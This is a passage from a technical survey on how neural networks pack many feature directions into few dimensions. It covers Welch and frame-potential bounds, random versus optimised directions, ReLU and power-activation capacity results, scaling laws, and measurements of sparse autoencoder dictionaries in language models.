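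The statistics of a small group of features may not be enough to predict the shape the group forms. Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between months from the co-occurrence matrix for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, and the months still formed a circle in the correct order. Words such as "ski" and "beach" are tied to particular seasons, and their co-occurrences with the months were enough to restore the order. An energy that included only the twelve months would have had no forces left after the deletion, so it would not have predicted a circle.

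## Hundreds of dimensions: coding bounds and large models

The layers of a language model have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and nobody knows the best way to place, say, 10,000 points on a sphere in 1,000 dimensions under Coulomb's law, the Tammes problem or the ReLU energy. Sphere geometry still gives lower bounds on how much the directions must overlap, and researchers have compared the feature directions of real models with these bounds. Random directions are an equally important baseline, because they already overlap very little in a space this large.

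### Two lower bounds on overlap

For N unit directions in m dimensions, with N greater than m, the frame potential (the sum of all squared inner products) is at least N²/m. Subtracting each direction's product with itself leaves the total-overlap bound,

Σ_{i≠j} (uᵢ · uⱼ)² ≥ N(N − m)/m.

Only tight frames reach this minimum. Dividing by the N(N − 1) ordered pairs gives a bound on the average squared overlap, and the largest overlap can't be smaller than the average. This gives the Welch bound, which Lloyd Welch published in 1974 for sets of signals:

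max_{i≠j} |uᵢ · uⱼ| ≥ √((N − m)/(m(N − 1))).

Directions reach the Welch bound only if they form an equiangular tight frame, which is a tight frame whose overlaps all have the same size. The triangle is one example, with overlaps of size 1/2, and the six axes through opposite corners of an icosahedron are another, with overlaps of size 0.447. Liu and colleagues note that a real equiangular tight frame in m dimensions can have at most m(m + 1)/2 directions.

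For 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, the squared overlaps of a direction with the others add to at least 9 on average. The average squared overlap is therefore at least 1/1111, so the largest overlap is at least 0.030, which corresponds to an angle of 88.3 degrees.

No arrangement of this size reaches the Welch bound exactly. If one did, every overlap would be 1/√1111 or −1/√1111. Multiplying the off-diagonal part of the Gram matrix by √1111 would then give a matrix of zeros, ones and minus ones with only two eigenvalues, −√1111 and 9√1111. But an integer matrix with the eigenvalue −√1111 must also have the eigenvalue +√1111, which is not one of the two.

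### Random directions

In m dimensions, the squared inner products of a unit direction with m perpendicular axes add up to 1, so the squared inner product of two random unit directions averages 1/m. The table compares 10,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions with the bounds.

| Measurement | Random directions | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared overlap | 0.0010 | 0.0009 |
| Largest overlap, ignoring sign | about 0.18 | 0.030 |
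| Standard deviation of overlap size | 0.019 | 0 |

For 10,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, the mean squared overlap is only 11 per cent higher than in the best possible arrangement. For N directions in m dimensions, the ratio between the two is (N − 1)/(N − m), so the excess falls to 1 per cent when there are 100 times as many directions as dimensions. But 10,000 directions form about 50 million pairs, a few of which are bound to be unusually close, and the closest pair overlaps about six times as much as the Welch bound requires.

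A space of m dimensions has room for exponentially many nearly orthogonal directions, but the usual proof guarantees a large number only if the tolerance ε is generous or m is very large. Two random directions overlap by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−mε²/2). Adding this up over all pairs shows that there are e^(mε²/4) directions of which no two overlap by more than ε. In 1,000 dimensions, this guarantees about 6 billion directions for ε = 0.3 and 22,000 for ε = 0.2, but only 12 for ε = 0.1, far fewer than the 1,000 perpendicular axes.

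Deliberate arrangements do much better at small tolerances. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) describes numerical searches in 768 dimensions, the width of the language model BERT, that fit about ten times as many directions as dimensions with overlaps around 0.1. It also notes that the theoretical bounds remain far from these results.

*Representational Capacity* (2026) compares random and optimised directions more systematically. For k random directions in d dimensions, the largest overlap is close to √(3.03 ln k / d), which gives 0.17 for the example above. The optimised directions were chosen to minimise the sum of overlaps raised to a power between 40 and 60, so the largest overlaps dominated the sum. The formula fits these directions poorly, with an average error of about 975 per cent even after refitting its constant. Their largest overlap depends mainly on the ratio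 of directions to dimensions.

### Opposite directions and the choice of decoder

Both bounds use t² or |t|, so they count opposite directions as overlapping completely and in effect apply to lines through the origin. The ReLU energy and spherical codes instead treat opposite directions as distinct, with no conflict between them.

By the Welch bound, any twelve directions in three dimensions include a pair whose overlap, the absolute value of their inner product, is at least 0.522. The twelve corners of an icosahedron satisfy this bound even though no two have an inner product above 0.447, because opposite corners have an inner product of −1 and therefore an overlap of 1. In general, if N directions have overlaps of at most ε, adding their opposites gives a spherical code of 2N points with no inner product above ε.

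Which quantity to compare with a bound therefore depends on the decoder:

| Decoder | Interference depends on | Suitable bound |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, average error | sum of t² | total-overlap bound |
| Linear, worst case with few active features | largest \|t\| | Welch bound |
| k-th power | sum of t²ᵏ | higher-order Welch bounds |
| ReLU | positive t only | spherical-code bounds |

The first row assumes that the decoder reads each feature along its own direction. A linear decoder with separate weights can do better. Shi and colleagues show that, for independent features of equal variance, the best such decoder reduces the total error of a tight frame by a factor of N/m. In the example, this lowers the error per feature from 9 times its variance to 0.9 times, so the decoder still loses 90 per cent of the variance.

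Sparse inputs are easier, and for them the largest overlap gives a simple guarantee. If at most k features are active, with values no larger than 1, their combined interference with any reading is at most k times the largest overlap. This bound stays below 1/2 for up to 16 active features when the largest overlap is 0.03, but for only two when it is 0.18. Shi and colleagues cite a theorem by Garg and colleagues that the number of dimensions needed by any single linear decoder with such a worst-case guarantee grows almost as fast as k². Decoders that search for the sparsest input consistent with the hidden layer need only about k log(N/k) dimensions.

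### What packing is worth to a ReLU network

With unit lengths and zero bias, 10,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions would be a poor choice for a ReLU network. Half of the squared overlap comes from positive inner products, so interference would add 5 to the loss per feature, compared with 1 for leaving a feature out.

Biases greatly reduce the cost. For the same random directions, the formula for equal lengths and biases, which assumes one active feature at a time, gives a cost of about 0.007 per feature. The best length is about 1.07 and the best bias is about −0.1, which is enough to remove nearly all of the interference. If every overlap could be as small as 0.03, the cost would be about 0.0007. Random directions therefore provide more than 99 per cent of the benefit that perfect packing would.

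Careful packing also helps little when many features are active at once. With 50 active features whose values are uniform between 0 and 1, the interference in a reading is typically about 0.13 for random directions and 0.12 for a tight frame. This interference is a sum of many small overlaps, so its size depends mainly on the average squared overlap, which random directions nearly minimize.

In two or three dimensions, a badly placed feature raises the loss substantially, so training pushes features strongly toward a particular shape. This pressure is much weaker in 1,000 dimensions, where the loss for identical, independent features differs less between a carefully packed arrangement and a random one.

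### A capacity theorem for power activations

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner proved how much their autoencoder with the output φ(z) = zᵏ can gain from superposition. They define the gain as how far its loss falls below that of a network that always outputs zero.

As before, k is odd, there is no bias, and active values are symmetric around zero. The theorem also assumes sufficiently many hidden dimensions m, more than mᵏ independent features, and active values with finite moments.

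Without superposition, the network represents at most m features, each of which adds a gain of order p. The best gain is then of order pm. With superposition, up to constants that depend only on k and the distribution of values, the best gain lies between

min(p·mᵏ, m·p^(1/k)) and p·mᵏ.

These two limits agree if p is at most 1/mᵏ, and superposition then multiplies the gain by a factor of order mᵏ⁻¹. This case is extremely sparse, since k = 3 and 1,000 dimensions would mean over a billion features, each active on at most one input in a billion. For denser data, the lower limit still exceeds pm by a factor of order p^(−(1−1/k)), which is 100 for k = 3 and p = 0.001. If the values also follow a strongly log-concave distribution (bell-shaped, similar to the normal one), the gain can't exceed order m at any density.

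Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner also optimised networks numerically with 6,000 features, 10 or 15 hidden dimensions, and k = 3. On very sparse data, the gain grew in proportion to p, as the theorem predicts. At higher densities the results were ambiguous, and the order of the gain there is an open problem.

The upper limit comes from rewriting (u · v)ᵏ as an ordinary inner product between two longer vectors, each with mᵏ entries. The entries of one are products of k coordinates of u, and the entries of the other are the corresponding products for v. The output is therefore a linear function of mᵏ numbers, and each independent combination of these numbers can add a gain of at most order p.

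For the lower limit, they construct mᵏ directions whose overlaps are all at most C/√m in size, where C depends only on k. This is the size of the Welch bound, apart from the constant. The pair potential is t²ᵏ, so the interference that one active feature causes in all the others adds up to at most

mᵏ · (C/√m)²ᵏ = C²ᵏ,

which doesn't grow with the number of dimensions. The network can therefore represent all mᵏ directions at once, as long as few enough features are active together.

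The construction uses finite fields, which are number systems with finitely many elements. If m is a power of two, each coordinate corresponds to one element x of the field with m elements, and each direction corresponds to one polynomial in x with only odd powers up to 2k − 1. The polynomial's value at x determines whether the coordinate is 1/√m or −1/√m. A theorem by André Weil shows that the signs of any two directions agree and disagree almost equally often, so every overlap is at most (2k − 2)/√m. With k = 2 and m = 1,024, this gives 1,048,576 directions with overlaps of at most 0.0625.

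*Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) states the higher-order Welch bounds, which suggest the same capacity. The average of t²ᵏ over all ordered pairs, including each direction paired with itself, is at least 1 divided by the binomial coefficient "m + k − 1 choose k". The self-pairs contribute 1/N to this average, so the bound forces overlap between different directions only when N exceeds the binomial coefficient. For m = 1,000 and k = 3, the coefficient is 167 million, about m³/6.

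Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner point out that random directions would have larger maximum overlaps, by a factor that grows like √(log m), and they doubt that gradient descent would find anything as structured as their construction. But the gain doesn't seem to require this structure, because their lower-limit argument uses only sums of powers of the overlaps. If t is the overlap between two random directions, t²ᵏ averages at most (2k − 1)!!/mᵏ, where (2k − 1)!! is the product of the odd numbers up to 2k − 1. For k = 3, the total interference between one active feature and m³ others therefore averages at most 15, however many dimensions there are. Random directions thus give a gain of the same order as the finite-field code.

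### Overlap and scaling laws

The errors of language models fall with size in a fairly regular power law, and Liu and colleagues attribute part of this decline to the 1/m in the bounds. They trained toy autoencoders on up to 10,240 features of unequal frequency, with about one active on a typical input. They controlled how many features the networks represented by either shrinking the weights during training or pushing every feature vector towards length one.

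When the networks left out most features, the loss came mainly from the missing features, and its dependence on m varied with how common those features were. The loss fell roughly in proportion to 1/m when all the features were represented. In the largest networks, the fitted exponents were 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three patterns of feature frequency. The loss fell faster for very unequal frequencies, because the most frequent features got more room.

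A typical overlap is about 1/√m, so the squared error it causes is of order 1/m. A negative bias doesn't change this scaling, because it must be about as large as the overlaps it removes, and the error it causes in active features grows with its square.

Liu and colleagues also found signs of a more orderly arrangement. Roughly m²/2 features, or all n if n was smaller, had vectors longer than one, and their average squared overlap was close to the minimum. When the features had similar frequencies, the sizes of these overlaps also varied much less than they would for random directions, as expected near an equiangular tight frame. This low variation is better evidence of packing than the low average, which random directions nearly match.

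The researchers then examined four families of language models: OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia. They treated each token as a feature and used the rows of the language-model head, the matrix that turns the final hidden layer into a score for every next token. The average squared overlap of these rows fell roughly like 1/m, but the data were too noisy to fit a line. After they allowed for a constant part of the loss that depends on the model family and the test text, the models' loss fell with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04.

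These overlaps indicate that the rows use the available dimensions fairly evenly. If the rows occupied only half of them, the average squared overlap would be about twice as large. But the average for random rows would also follow 1/m, so the measurement isn't evidence that training packs tokens efficiently. Shi and colleagues add that the match in exponents doesn't establish what mechanism makes the loss fall. A more direct test would be to change the interference in a model and check whether the loss changes as predicted.

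### Trained dictionaries compared with random ones

In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) tested whether closeness to the bound is a sign of good packing and found that it isn't.

They give each set of directions its best linear decoder and measure the remaining interference. This depends on the leverage hᵢ of each direction, a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the other directions cover it less:

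hᵢ = uᵢᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹uᵢ.

The leverages hᵢ always add up to m. With the best decoder, the squared interference in the reading of feature i is 1/hᵢ − 1, so the average is lowest when all leverages equal m/N. This minimum is N/m − 1, or 9 in the example above. Borobia and colleagues divide the actual average by this minimum, so a ratio of 1 means only that the leverages are all equal.

Seven sets of random directions, with between 4.5 and 85 times as many directions as dimensions, had ratios between 1.0000 and 1.0005. Repeating a set of m perpendicular directions several times gives a ratio of exactly 1, although no decoder can tell apart features that share a direction.

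Borobia and colleagues then measured 40 weight matrices from published models: 24 from sparse autoencoders, whose decoder holds one direction for each extracted feature, and 16 directly from the layers of a language model. The ratios ranged from 1.0055 to 1.2018, and each was higher than the ratio for the same number of random directions in the same dimension. The highest came from a layer of Qwen3-8B, where the interference was 20 per cent above the minimum. Making the dictionary 16 times wider raised the ratio only from 1.067 to 1.073.

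The extraction method might have caused the unevenness. A test of this possibility used ten pairs of published sparse autoencoders for the small language model SmolLM2-135M. In each pair, one autoencoder had learned from the trained model and the other from a copy with random weights. The random-copy autoencoders had ratios of only 1.0038 to 1.0065, and in all ten pairs the trained-model autoencoder had the higher ratio. The excess therefore seems to come from what the language model has learned, although the comparison covers only this one model.

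Correlated features are a likely reason, since networks often give them overlapping directions. Measured against the bound, this looks like inefficiency.

Miller and colleagues found a similar lack of packing in a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features, attached to the middle of Gemma 2 2B. Further training with a penalty on the squared overlaps between feature directions steadily reduced these overlaps, which shows that they had not been at their minimum. After the researchers adapted the language model to the altered directions, it solved school mathematics problems about as accurately as it did without the penalty.

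The extraction method also affects what such comparisons find. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) reports that the overlaps between feature directions in standard sparse autoencoders cluster sharply around zero. It attributes this to the autoencoders choosing all active features in one step, which favours directions that don't interfere. A version that chooses features one after another learned some closely aligned directions, as long as those features weren't active together. A peak at zero isn't evidence of packing, though, since random directions in a high-dimensional space also produce one.

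*Representational Capacity* suggests the opposite for token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at a model's input. It concludes that the formula for random directions can't account for how tightly trained embeddings are packed. However, it assumes that its optimised directions imitate what gradient descent does in training, and the dictionaries Borobia and colleagues measured don't support that assumption for extracted features.

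### Telling a packed arrangement from a random one

The largest overlaps are better evidence of whether features are well packed or randomly placed than the average squared overlap, which can't distinguish the two when features greatly outnumber dimensions. Among 10,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, some pairs overlap by nearly 0.18, whereas a well-packed set would have no overlaps that large. Liu and colleagues used a second test, the spread of overlap sizes.

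For a ReLU network, the signs of the inner products provide a third way to distinguish learned features from random directions. Random directions have as many large negative inner products as large positive ones, whereas a network that exploits the ReLU should have few large positive ones but may have many large negative ones. Even a few antipodal pairs would stand out, because this many random directions in this dimension practically never include a pair with an inner product below −0.2.

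Borobia and colleagues developed a further test, which finds the number of simultaneously active features at which a linear threshold first fails to detect some feature reliably. They applied it to small networks with twice as many features as dimensions, trained to minimise the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors heavily. In 200 dimensions, the average limit was 8.0 for trained networks and 6.2 for random directions, although interference in both was within half a per cent of the minimum. When they fixed random directions and trained only the decoder, the limit was 5.9, so the improvement came from moving the directions.

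This advantage shrinks as the networks grow. The trained limit was 42 per cent higher than the random one in 50 dimensions and 18 per cent higher in 400. Longer training might change this, since all the networks trained for the same number of steps. With the ordinary squared error, the same task produced some very short feature vectors, and the interference rose to between 19 and 32 times the minimum.

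*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a linear decoder can read features accurately even when their directions almost coincide, so we can't infer how the directions are arranged from accurate readings alone. The directions must be nearly perpendicular only if the feature vectors and the decoder's vectors all have lengths close to one.

Counting features doesn't help distinguish packed directions from random ones either. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effective number of features in a layer from how evenly a sparse autoencoder's total activation is spread over its features. The estimate agreed well with the known answer in toy networks, but it depends on activations, not on angles, so it would be the same for both arrangements if their activations were the same.

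In a real model, these tests also have to allow for correlation, because overlap between features that usually occur together can reduce the loss. A fair test would check whether features that are rarely active together overlap less than random directions do.

### Features that are not single directions

All these comparisons assume that each feature has one direction. Shi and colleagues cite studies of language models in which some concepts span several dimensions and some quantities vary along curves.

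The total-overlap bound extends easily to features that each occupy a subspace. Suppose there are K subspaces of dimension r, and let Pᵢ be the projection onto the i-th. The eigenvalue argument behind the minimum of the frame potential then gives

Σ_{i≠j} trace(PᵢPⱼ) ≥ Kr(Kr − m)/m.

For 5,000 planes in 1,000 dimensions, the right-hand side is 90,000, the same as for 10,000 separate directions. But the sum for planes leaves out overlaps between directions in the same plane, which the sum for separate directions would include.

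Suppose a sparse autoencoder represents a circular feature, such as the months of the year, with twelve directions spaced evenly around a circle. Neighbouring directions are then 30 degrees apart and overlap by 0.87, so they would score very poorly on a test for packing, even if the plane of the circle were perpendicular to every other feature. A wider autoencoder could divide the same circle into more directions, even closer together. The number of points N, which every bound in this section requires, would then depend on the width of the autoencoder as well as on the model.
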